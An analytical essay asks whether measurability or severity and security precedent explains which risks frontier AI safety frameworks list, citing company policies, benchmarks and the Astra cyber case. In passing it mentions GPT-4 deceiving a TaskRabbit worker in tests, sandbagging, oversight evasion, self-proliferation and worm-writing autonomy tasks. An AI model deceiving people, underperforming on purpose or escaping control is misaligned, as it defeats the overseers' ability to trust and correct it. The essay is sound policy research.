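# Does measurability explain which AI risks count as catastrophic?

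## How a risk gets into a frontier AI framework

A frontier AI framework is a policy in which a developer of the most capable AI models states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, dates the first version of its policy to September 2023. Governments and companies endorsed the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve developers with a published framework. These policies began as voluntary promises, but the research institute GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

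Most frameworks list the same few risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber offence, and AI that acts or improves itself beyond human control. Most leave out slow harms to society as a whole, such as people losing their say over an economy that AI largely runs. One explanation is that companies know how to test a model for the listed risks but not for the others. Judging that explanation requires knowing what companies do with a risk once they have listed it.

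The bar for listing a risk is high. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines catastrophic risk more loosely, as the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, with existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. On its face, this definition could include slow, society-wide harms, but the thresholds Anthropic then sets are narrower.

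### From a path to harm to a safeguard

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, outlines the process in *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Developers identify risks, set thresholds, assess models and apply mitigations, with rules for who oversees the process. Cyber offence is a good worked example because OpenAI took a real model through these steps in the summer of 2026.

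The companies start with a path to harm, which they call a threat model. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* begins with an outcome to prevent: a cyberattack that causes mass casualties or large financial losses and that AI has made cheaper or easier to carry out. Experts then work backwards to a scenario that could produce it. In one scenario, an AI system breaks into an organisation with ordinary defences, moves from machine to machine and steals or ransoms its most valuable data, at much lower cost to attackers than today. Meta then identifies the abilities a model would need to do this, including planning a whole intrusion without setting off alarms and writing malware that common detection tools miss. Meta concedes that a catastrophe would also depend on many things outside the model, but its evaluations concentrate on the model's contribution.

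The next step is to set a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which predetermined safeguards become necessary. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its main thresholds on the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause the harm in question. OpenAI sets two levels for each risk. In cyber offence, a model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate an entire operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before the release of a High model and during the development of a Critical one.

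Developers then run evaluations to estimate a model's dangerous capabilities. Meta starts with simple capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the model must exploit a weakness to find hidden text. The model gets ten attempts at each. If it scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates its cyber risk "moderate or lower" and stops testing. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk "high" and runs more realistic tests. One result that would confirm the rating is a complete attack on a simulated corporate network that triggers no alerts from the standard defences. Meta typically tests a version of the model without safeguards and gives it suitable tools, so that the result is an upper bound on the danger. As a margin for error, Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below the critical level, to give warning before a model reaches that level between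 two rounds of full testing.

When a model crosses the threshold, the company applies two main kinds of safeguards. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who steals them can remove the developer's protections. Deployment measures limit what users can get from the model or what it can do on its own. They include training it to refuse requests, monitoring its use and checking who its users are. The company then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and that judgement can depend on what competitors do. Google DeepMind, for example, may take into account that another public model has similar abilities and weaker protections, because its own release would then add little risk.

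OpenAI's model Astra went through this process. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that its evaluations and outside or in-house expert assessments could not rule out the Critical level. By 18 August, before it had confirmed the rating, OpenAI was monitoring all use of Astra with tools, had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and was holding back its largest planned training run, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It was also responding to a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first.

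For a Critical model, the OpenAI framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI described a partial stop, with some Astra training continuing under stricter controls. The threshold clearly had expensive consequences. But OpenAI's own leadership decides which safeguards are adequate, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee.

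### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

OpenAI's High level for biology is an example of a capability threshold. A model reaches this level if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. This added help is called uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with other available tools. The threshold doesn't include an estimate of how many people would try or succeed.

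A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. For example, a hypothetical rule might bar a company from releasing a model if the release would add more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. Such a rule is closer to what people care about, but applying it requires estimates of how many would-be attackers there are, how often the safeguards will fail, and how well hospitals or network defenders will cope. Tests of the model can't provide those estimates. The Frontier Model Forum describes capability thresholds as the current best practice and as a proxy for risk, meaning that companies measure capabilities because they expect them to track risk, which they can't measure directly.

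The companies' own labels can mislead. Meta's "risk thresholds" rate how much a model could contribute to a threat scenario, so they are closer to capability thresholds in the sense used here. Some thresholds on current lists also depend on more than a model's abilities. One of Anthropic's applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so whether a system meets it depends partly on where people use it. Another, for automated research, counts as crossed if Anthropic's models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost. It also counts as crossed if AI progress is running, or looks set to run, at twice its earlier pace and automation plausibly explains much of the change. Google DeepMind likewise has a threshold that a model meets when its use has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates. Checking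 this requires observing a whole field over time, which is much closer to measuring a society than to scoring a model on a capture-the-flag puzzle.

### What four companies list

The table shows the categories for which four large developers set thresholds.

| Company and version | Weapons | Cyber offence | Autonomy or loss of control | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical | Yes | AI self-improvement | None |
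| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological | No | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Yes | Machine-learning research and development; stealth and situational awareness | Harmful manipulation |
| Meta, version 2 (undated) | Chemical and biological | Yes | Loss of control | None |

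The four frameworks agree, but less closely than the phrase "standard list" suggests. Only Google DeepMind sets a threshold for all of CBRN. OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological threats as a "Research Category", which it studies without yet holding models to a threshold. Within its combined biological and chemical category, it prioritises biological tests. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyber offence. Only Google DeepMind lists harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a scale that causes severe harm, and it marks that threshold as exploratory.

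Companies differ most on the last part of the standard list. OpenAI tracks whether a model can speed up AI research, including research that improves the model itself. Google DeepMind also asks whether a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. Meta instead defined loss of control as what happens when two existing safeguards fail, namely developers' ability to assess a system before release and their ability to monitor it in operation.

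OpenAI's entry may soon be out of date, since the company announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework. In May, it had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). This second document covers cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The framework under revision leaves out manipulation, even though the company, models and testers are the same. This is an early hint that the ability to test for a risk may not be the only thing that decides where it appears.

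### Risks without a culprit or a malfunction

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's 2019 essay, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, offers a distinction that helps describe the risks the lists leave out. People tend to sort the dangers of AI into accidents, in which a system does something its makers did not intend, and misuse, in which someone uses a system to cause harm. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, where a Machine fails or a person acts maliciously. The essay adds a third category, structure, which covers the ways AI changes the incentives and balance of power that people and institutions face. For example, if AI made it much easier to locate an opponent's hidden nuclear missiles, each side would have more reason to fear a disarming first strike, and so more reason to strike early. This could lead to war even if every system worked as designed and nobody had wanted one.

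Structure also affects how companies build AI, because competition can push a developer to take less care. Anthropic argues in its framework that if one developer paused to add protections while the others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Of these categories, the standard list mostly covers misuse (weapons and cyber offence) and accidents (loss of control). None of the four frameworks has a separate entry for structural risk, which requires neither a malicious user nor a malfunctioning model, but it appears under other entries. Google DeepMind names structural risks among the dangers that automated AI research could increase. Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions rapid disruption of the global balance of power and extends in principle to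 energy, robotics and weapons development. For now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because it is "more tractable to assess" than the other fields. Meta leaves some gradual harms to internal processes outside its framework.

Gradual disempowerment is an extreme form of structural risk. Jan Kulveit and colleagues described it in a 2025 paper of that name as a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. They argue that these systems serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, consumers, taxpayers, soldiers, and creators and audiences of culture. If AI does more of this work, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Each replacement may be sensible by itself, since the AI is cheaper or better at the job, but losses in one area can weaken people's position in the next. For example, companies that no longer depend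 on human labour can use their wealth to influence the state. The process could become irreversible without any single model crossing a line that a developer could have drawn beforehand.

It is unclear whether measurability decided the standard list. OpenAI makes it one of five written criteria for the risks it tracks, but weapons and cyberattacks were also grave dangers that governments had worried about long before anyone built a test for a language model. It is also unclear whether a structural risk could ever have a threshold, perhaps one based on a measure of a society or a market instead of a model, or whether something in the nature of these risks rules that out.

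## The case that measurability decided the list

The best documentary evidence for the measurability explanation is a set of criteria that OpenAI added to its framework in April 2025. The criteria, which OpenAI says were partly influenced by Meta's earlier ones, determine which capabilities become Tracked Categories, the areas that get OpenAI's closest attention. OpenAI measures these capabilities whenever it deploys a model that might reach a new threshold, and it prepares safeguards for them in advance. A capability qualifies if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

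### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI calls a risk plausible if someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm. In biology, the path might start with a novice asking a model for laboratory advice and end with the release of a pathogen. The harm is severe if it reaches OpenAI's bar for deaths, injuries or economic damage. The risk is net new if the same kind of attacker could not have caused the harm at the same scale and cost with tools available in, say, 2021. So a weapon that a state laboratory could build without AI can still be a net new risk if a novice could build it only with a model's help.

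A risk counts as measurable only if OpenAI "can construct or adopt capability evaluations" that closely track the potential for harm. OpenAI therefore has to measure something a model can do, not the harm itself or its likelihood, and "can construct" allows it to build the test later. For biological weapons, its tests check whether a model supplies sensitive information at each of five stages, from the first idea to the release.

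The last criterion requires that people feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to repair it, so a slow harm that nobody can reverse would meet the criterion. OpenAI justified tracking AI self-improvement partly by calling the risk "potentially irremediable".

This makes the measurability criterion more important than it first appears. Kulveit and colleagues describe a causal path to gradual disempowerment, and the outcome would be grave, new and possibly irreversible. A sceptic could still reject the path as too speculative, or object that lost influence is not the same as deaths or financial losses. But gradual disempowerment fails most clearly on measurability, because it is hard to name a test of a single model whose score would closely track how much say people have over their economy or government. This assessment applies OpenAI's criteria but is not OpenAI's own.

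OpenAI keeps another list, the Research Categories, for areas that don't qualify as Tracked Categories. It puts a capability there either because the area needs more research before anyone can measure it rigorously, or because the capability does no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards that OpenAI relies on elsewhere. The list includes long-range autonomy, self-replication and sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these areas, and it plans to make self-replication a Tracked Category if it matures. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the Tracked Categories as areas where the company has "mature evaluations".

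OpenAI also has a practical reason to prefer risks it can test for. It now releases models more often, so it wants automated evaluations that it can repeat each time, with passing and failing scores fixed beforehand. If a model stays below those scores, the company's safety advisers can conclude that it hasn't crossed a threshold and ask for nothing more. If they have doubts, they can order slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. A risk that took a year of labour-market data to assess would fit badly into this routine.

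The dates count against the idea that these criteria produced the list. OpenAI wrote the criteria in 2025, more than a year after companies began listing weapons, cyber offence and autonomy. The preference for testing is older than the criteria, since OpenAI made tracking risk "via evaluations" the first of five elements in its original framework. But OpenAI also wrote there that it "will be building" those evaluations, so it had chosen the risks before it finished the tests.

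### Why a promise needs a test

Safety frameworks are promises about models that do not exist yet. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, explained why such promises need something to test. He had worked with METR in 2023 on the ideas behind the first frameworks, so he is well placed to say what their designers wanted. He is not neutral, though, as he discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

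In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to delay a model that crosses a capability threshold if the protections aren't ready. Karnofsky calls such an ability a tripwire capability. In his main example, the model can advise an attacker who has a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. The model crosses the threshold if its advice gives this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where determined users reliably fail to get that advice, and store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the model.

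Part of the appeal is political. People who expect dangerous models soon can accept the commitment because they expect it to bring protections soon, and people who think such models are far off can accept it because they expect it to require little more than testing. This bargain works only if both sides would recognise when the condition is met. With a condition such as "if AI starts to erode democracy", one side could claim it had been met and the other could deny it indefinitely.

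Outsiders also need a condition they can recognise. Karnofsky expects that if-then commitments will eventually depend on external auditors and regulation, and an auditor can't check whether a company kept a promise without knowing when the promise applied. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the GovAI researchers Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) add that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk is acceptable. A limit fixed in advance makes that harder, but they point out that a company that can't change the limit has more reason to produce a low estimate of the risk. That favours triggers whose results leave less room for judgement.

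The Astra case gives this argument some support, since OpenAI paused work on the mere possibility that the model had crossed a threshold written 16 months earlier. But the Hugging Face incident was also pushing OpenAI to act, so the threshold doesn't fully explain the pause.

Karnofsky, who helped to design these policies, writes that if-then commitments are "not a good fit for all risks from AI", and singles out risks that build up over many small incidents. This comes close to the measurability explanation, but his reason is a little different. He thinks such risks may be too hard to anticipate and prepare for, and that people may do better to notice them and react. A harm can be easy to measure and still belong in that group. For example, statistical offices already track the share of national income that goes to workers, and a government could respond to a fall in that share without having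 made any commitment before a model existed.

Three months later, Karnofsky made testing an explicit requirement in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), which proposed five criteria for a good tripwire. The capability has a plausible threat model, requires protections that are hard to put in place, and might arrive fairly soon. It could also cause enormous damage, which he defines as a substantial chance of more than $10 billion or a smaller but real chance of more than $100 billion. Finally, its description can guide the design of "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so.

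A limit eval for weapons might test whether a model can lead an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making a real weapon. Such a test is slow and expensive, but cheaper tests can check for skills the model would need first. A model that lacks those skills would presumably fail the limit eval too. If a model passes the limit eval, developers have no harder test left that could reassure them, and Karnofsky argues that they should then act as though the danger may be real.

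This requirement affected what he chose. AI persuasion could go wrong in many ways, but Karnofsky proposed only one tripwire for it, a dramatic increase in how many people a professional campaign can sway per dollar. Researchers already estimate what it costs to change a vote through television advertising or canvassing. An expert could design a campaign around AI and compare it with the older methods on randomly assigned volunteers. Karnofsky set aside other dangers of persuasion and misinformation, noting that few people had concrete plans for testing them. He also focused on automated AI research and left robotics and surveillance research for later, partly because he thought AI research might be easier to evaluate.

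All this is good evidence that testability affects how people word an entry, but weaker evidence that it affects which risks they consider in the first place. Karnofsky took his four broad areas (chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, persuasion and autonomy) from work already under way, and he remarked that companies had published their tripwires with little explanation of how they chose them. He also admitted that the damage from a manipulated election or a major cyberattack is hard to quantify, yet he kept both on his list. He insisted on measuring the model's ability but was willing to guess at the harm.

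### Why developers test capabilities and not risks

Regulators in older industries often limit the risk itself. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that the probability of failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should be at most one in a billion per flight hour. In Britain, nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. These industries have long records of accidents and near misses to draw on.

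AI developers have no such record. The events they fear most are rare and severe, and nobody has a good understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence about attackers and weak points in society.

Koessler and colleagues compare capability and risk with a third possible basis for a threshold, the computing power used in training. Computing power is easy to measure but a very rough guide to danger. Capability is a better guide and is still easier to measure than risk. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that decision to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. The industry has also come to rely mainly on capability thresholds, but without first deciding how much risk is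 acceptable. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, calls capability thresholds the most commonly used type and an "effective compromise" between computing power and risk.

Biology is an example of this compromise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the frameworks of six member companies. The companies all ask roughly whether a model can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. Researchers can test this by giving one group the model and another group only the internet. But the companies leave "significant" undefined and choose different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic used the online resources of 2023.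 The Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers still have to use their judgement. Even for this risk, "measurable" means that developers can gather relevant evidence, not that a single score is decisive.

None of this yet explains why a whole class of risks is missing, because Koessler and colleagues compare kinds of threshold for a risk that someone has already chosen. The measurability explanation must add that once developers require every trigger to be something a model can do, a harm gets an entry only if it depends on an ability that someone can test. An automated break-in depends on such an ability, but a slow loss of workers' bargaining power, spread over the decisions of thousands of firms, has no obvious one behind it. On this view, structural risks dropped out when developers chose the unit of measurement, without anyone having to judge them unimportant.

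Koessler and colleagues seem to have worried about something like this, the strongest form of the explanation. They suggest that companies and regulators might begin with harms that are relatively easy to measure, such as deaths. But they warn against neglecting discrimination, disinformation or societal disruption just because these are harder to measure, and they call for extra work on suitable metrics.

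The same paper also gives another reason for leaving structural harms out. Its authors suggest that a threshold might count only first-order effects, so that an attack by a user would count but harm to workers displaced by AI would not. They worry that including every indirect contribution would bring in a tremendous number of cases. Such a rule would exclude many structural risks even if someone measured them perfectly. Because indirect harms are usually also hard to measure, it will often be difficult to tell which reason kept a risk off a list.

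Critics of the frameworks have stated this explanation most plainly. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) write in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that sorting risks by capability "leaves out other systemic risks", such as the deterioration of democratic norms and large-scale discrimination. They add that this lets the industry avoid accountability for those outcomes.

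In November 2024, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published a draft that defined intolerable risks only by capabilities for malicious use. By February 2025, after a workshop and a new draft of the EU's code of practice, they had added risks that go beyond capabilities, and their final list includes discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. The available tests are unlikely to have changed much in those three months. This supports the idea that thinking in terms of capabilities narrows a list, but it also suggests that people can stop thinking that way when someone objects. Companies may find that harder because, unlike these researchers, they have to run the tests before a release.

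### Three versions of the claim

"Measurability decided the list" could mean at least three things. Measurability may have been necessary, so that companies never listed a risk they couldn't test for. It may have been one factor among several, so that a better test strengthened the case for listing a risk. Or it may have been the main reason companies listed some grave risks and left out others that were just as grave.

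The necessity claim can be true and still explain very little about which risks were listed. International travelers need passports, but that doesn't explain why some of them fly to Lisbon. Similarly, companies might have insisted on tests for every listed risk and still have chosen the risks almost entirely on other grounds.

| Version of the claim | Measurable risks left off | Hard-to-measure risks put on |
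|---|---|---|
| Necessary condition | Any number, because a risk can fail on other grounds | None |
| One weight among several | Some, each with a weakness elsewhere, such as low severity | Some, each with strengths that make up for poor tests |
| Main cause | Few, among risks of similar severity | Few, and changes to the list should mostly follow changes in the tests |

Taken literally, OpenAI's criteria support the claim that a risk must be measurable to count as catastrophic, at least for OpenAI's own Tracked Categories. They don't show that measurability was the main factor in choosing those categories, because a risk that fails any of the other four criteria doesn't qualify either.

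If companies leave a measurable risk off their lists, that counts only against the claim that measurability is the main cause of what they include, and only if the risk is grave enough. Fraud is a doubtful example. A developer could probably test how well a model runs scams, but Karnofsky argues that banks would respond to early cases with better detection before the losses became catastrophic. Cyber offence is a better example. Anthropic leaves it out of its thresholds, although other developers routinely test for it.

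The weighting claim is the hardest to refute because its defenders can explain almost any exception by pointing to some other weight. It still implies that companies should become more likely to list a risk when a better test for it appears and nothing else changes.

The timing of the tests matters for all three versions. Listing a risk gives a company a reason to pay for tests of it, so listed risks would end up better measured than unlisted ones even if companies had chosen them for other reasons. A match between today's list and today's tests is therefore weak evidence that measurability decided the list. The fair comparison is with the tests that existed when a company first listed the risk.

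The early policies fit the necessity claim poorly on that comparison. In a passage Karnofsky quotes, Anthropic named biological weapons as its first area of effort but left the threat models and capabilities to be determined later with experts' help. He found the companies' early tripwires too vague to show how anyone should test for them. The tests the companies described were easy, such as whether a model could answer questions about chemical and biological weapons, which is far from guiding an amateur through making one. A defender of the claim could reply that companies only had to believe someone would be able to build a proper test, which is all that OpenAI's "can construct" requires. But then the claim depends on what people at these companies expected in 2023 to be able to measure, which is much harder to establish than which tests they had.

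## The case that severity and security precedent decided the list

The rival explanation puts the risks first and the tests second. On this view, developers listed weapons and cyberattacks because these could kill many people quickly and because governments had guarded against them for decades. They listed loss of control because some researchers feared it could end even worse. Companies and governments then paid for tests of the risks they had already chosen. (Companies may also have preferred a list that left their ordinary business alone, which could be true whichever of the two explanations is right.)

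If the rival is right, the risks should appear on lists before anyone had good ways to measure them. In 2023, they mostly did.

### The lists of 2023 and the benchmarks that followed

In May 2023, four months before the first company framework, a group that included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic named nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*). Four of the nine roughly match what is now the standard list: acquiring weapons, cyber offence, building new AI systems, and "self-proliferation", in which a model escapes its developer's computers and pays for its own computing power. The other five are deception, persuasion, political strategy, long-term planning and a model's awareness of its own situation. But the group observed that very few existing evaluations targeted extreme risks.

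Anthropic published the first framework that September. It covered models that act and replicate on their own, as well as misuse, with CBRN weapons and cyberattacks as examples. Anthropic was still developing its tests for biological weapons with outside experts, and it expected to start on the other CBRN weapons and on cyber offence "in the near future". In each of these areas, it planned for experts to first describe who might attack whom and how, then decide which new abilities would make such an attack much more likely, and only then look for something measurable that would reveal those abilities.

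Governments named similar dangers in November. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union expressed special concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI amplifying disinformation. They also mentioned problems of keeping AI under control. They put evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing on their agenda for later work, so they were evidently willing to name a danger without a test for it.

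In an update for the same summit, OpenAI announced that it would track cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation. It described empirical understanding of catastrophic risk as "nascent". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. The company had looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" that any catastrophe it could reasonably envision would have to set off. It called its risk-level estimates speculative, and its sample scorecard uses placeholder letters for results. In one hypothetical test, trained biologists write instructions for developing a dangerous agent, some using only a search engine and others also using GPT. The scorecard lists the two groups' scores as "X% vs X%". On the day of the release, Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, told a reporter, "We really need to have science", according to Axios' *OpenAI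 touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023).

Most of the well-known public benchmarks came later. Meta released CyberSecEval, which includes tests of whether a model will help with cyberattacks, in the same month as OpenAI's draft. In March 2024, a group of academics and AI safety researchers published WMDP, which has more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Google DeepMind published a suite of dangerous-capability tests the same month. Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, came out in August 2024. METR released RE-Bench, which compares models with human experts at AI research engineering, in November 2024. The Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories, followed in April 2025.

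| Date | List or benchmark | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | List by Shevlane and colleagues | Nine capabilities, including weapons, cyber offence, persuasion and self-proliferation |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy | CBRN, cyber offence, autonomy and replication |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation, problems of control |
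| December 2023 | OpenAI's draft framework | Cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, autonomy |
| December 2023 | CyberSecEval | Cyber offence and insecure code |
| March 2024 | WMDP | Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity |
| March 2024 | Google DeepMind's test suite | Persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, self-reasoning |
| August 2024 | Cybench | Cyber offence |
| November 2024 | RE-Bench | AI research and development |
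| April 2025 | Virology Capabilities Test | Biology |

For weapons, the lists came well before the public benchmarks. This rules out the simplest version of the measurability explanation, in which companies listed whatever the available benchmarks covered. Private tests, which companies had already begun to run, could still have influenced the lists.

### The tests that already existed

ARC Evals, the group now called METR, tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. During the tests, they had GPT-4 write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. OpenAI and outside testers also tried GPT-4 on cyber operations and on buying certain chemicals. Google DeepMind was developing a test of manipulation called Make-me-say, a game in which the model must get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word. Shevlane and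 colleagues describe all this as early work. By September, Anthropic had also run biological tests on a model similar to Claude 2.

The most developed test in Anthropic's first policy was for autonomy. Anthropic gave five sample tasks, each of which it thought would take a human expert two to eight hours. In one, the model has to write a simple worm that spreads a language-model agent to poorly secured machines on a small network. In another, it has to break into a mock version of Anthropic's own service and get free access. A model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten tries, and it crosses the threshold if it passes half the tasks. Anthropic called the tasks placeholders, but it had no test as definite for biological weapons.

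Anthropic listed both biological weapons and autonomy, which is awkward for both the measurability explanation and the severity and precedent explanation. Biological weapons had a long history as a security problem but no settled test, while autonomy had the beginnings of a test but almost no history as a security problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* recounts that ARC Evals helped Anthropic write the policy, so people who had built the autonomy tests also helped shape the first framework. That may be one reason autonomy was included. A defender of the severity and precedent explanation can reply that they built those tests because they already feared autonomous AI. That is probably true, but having a test may also have made it easier to get this fear into a company's policy.

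Having a test was clearly not enough to put a risk on the list. In 2023, researchers already had tests for gender and racial bias, toxic language and truthfulness, and these were much more established than anything they had for weapons. Anthropic handled bias, toxicity and misinformation outside its framework, which it reserved for extreme risks. Those who favour the measurability explanation can accept that companies first set aside harms that weren't grave enough, but this means that severity excluded many harms before measurability could affect the list.

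Anthropic's first policy also contains the best evidence against the view that severity and security precedent decided the list. Near the end of its evaluation protocol, Anthropic explains that it focused on the catastrophes it thought likely to come first and "for which we expect to be able to design reasonable assessments". So at least one company chose its focus partly by what it expected to be able to measure. Anthropic was explaining which tests it would run, not which risks count as catastrophic. But the policy's promises depend on tests, so a risk without a test has little effect on what the company has promised to do.

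The dates therefore support the severity and security precedent explanation over the claim that risks were listed because benchmarks for them already existed. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that risks were listed because tests for them were expected.

### What the listed risks have in common

Some companies have published criteria for selecting risks that do not separately require a risk to be measurable. Meta (2025) published a framework in February that covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. To be included, a risk had to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. About ten weeks later, OpenAI adopted nearly the same four criteria and added "measurable" as a fifth.

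Meta did consider measurement. It counted a risk as plausible only if there was a causal path to the catastrophe and at least one scenario along that path that could be simulated. OpenAI kept the causal path under "plausible" and made testing a separate criterion. Meta's version seems a little easier to satisfy, because it didn't require a test that closely tracks the potential for harm. Meta admitted that the science of evaluation was not robust enough to quantify uplift definitively, and left the final assessment to senior managers advised by experts. It still considered cyber, chemical and biological risks the most urgent, and didn't want to spread its efforts across "a wide range of theoretical risks".

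The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives four similar features of the risks for which a framework is especially valuable: a model increases the risk beyond what existing tools allow, the risk is severe and large in scale, it has a credible path to extreme harm, and it could strike at once or become irreversible. Measurability is not among them, even though OpenAI is a member and had published its five criteria two months earlier. The Forum also counts autonomous AI among the areas of emerging consensus, while conceding that the threat is entirely novel and lacks "established assessment frameworks". This is good evidence that developers will list a risk they can't yet measure well. It is weaker evidence about their original motives, since the Forum was explaining in 2025 a list that its members had largely settled in 2023.

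AI companies judge severity much as emergency planners do, by deaths and economic damage, though the amounts differ. The Frontier Model Forum points out that Britain's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of economic damage. Anthropic's first policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe.

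Speed and irreversibility explain why companies would want thresholds in advance. Once a pathogen spreads or a cyberattack shuts down hospitals, there may be no time to design safeguards, and a company can't learn from its first mistake if it can't undo the damage. People may be able to notice a slow harm and react to it, as Karnofsky argued. This reason for leaving out slow harms would apply even if there were an excellent test for them.

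Companies could also draw on existing institutions for weapons and cyber offence. Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Developers took threat modelling from cybersecurity and national security. OpenAI may consult the US government and its partners when it assesses a risk, and it also considers legal and policy mandates. Companies can hire career specialists in biological weapons, which international treaties already ban. No comparable profession exists for the risk of people losing influence over their government, and any definition of that harm would be politically contentious.

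The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that governments generally acknowledge the listed risks, whereas culture may affect how people see other AI risks. It adds that this agreement makes the listed risks especially suitable for technical assessments and defined thresholds. If so, the two explanations overlap, because precedent settles what counts as harm, and agreement on that makes it much easier to decide what to measure.

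Precedent alone can't explain the list, however. The governments at Bletchley named disinformation alongside cybersecurity and biotechnology, but most of the current frameworks compared earlier have no threshold for it. Few dangers have more institutions devoted to them than nuclear weapons, but of the four companies, only Google DeepMind sets a threshold for them. FEMA, the US disaster agency, also includes extraordinary disruption to "national morale, and/or government functions" in its definition of a catastrophic incident. Companies could have used that precedent to justify a category for some structural risks.

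### Harm that one model causes directly

This explanation's strongest evidence on structural risks is the definition in Anthropic's first policy, which limited catastrophic risk to devastation that an AI model directly causes and that wouldn't have happened without it. When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2023) gave as examples terrorists or states using a model to create biological weapons, and models causing destruction by acting against their designers' intentions. In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic said it meant "direct damage rather than broader societal processes" in which AI may play an indirect role. It called those processes important but put them outside the policy's scope. So the first framework already excluded most structural risks, and the reason Anthropic gave was that the damage would be indirect, not that nobody could measure it.

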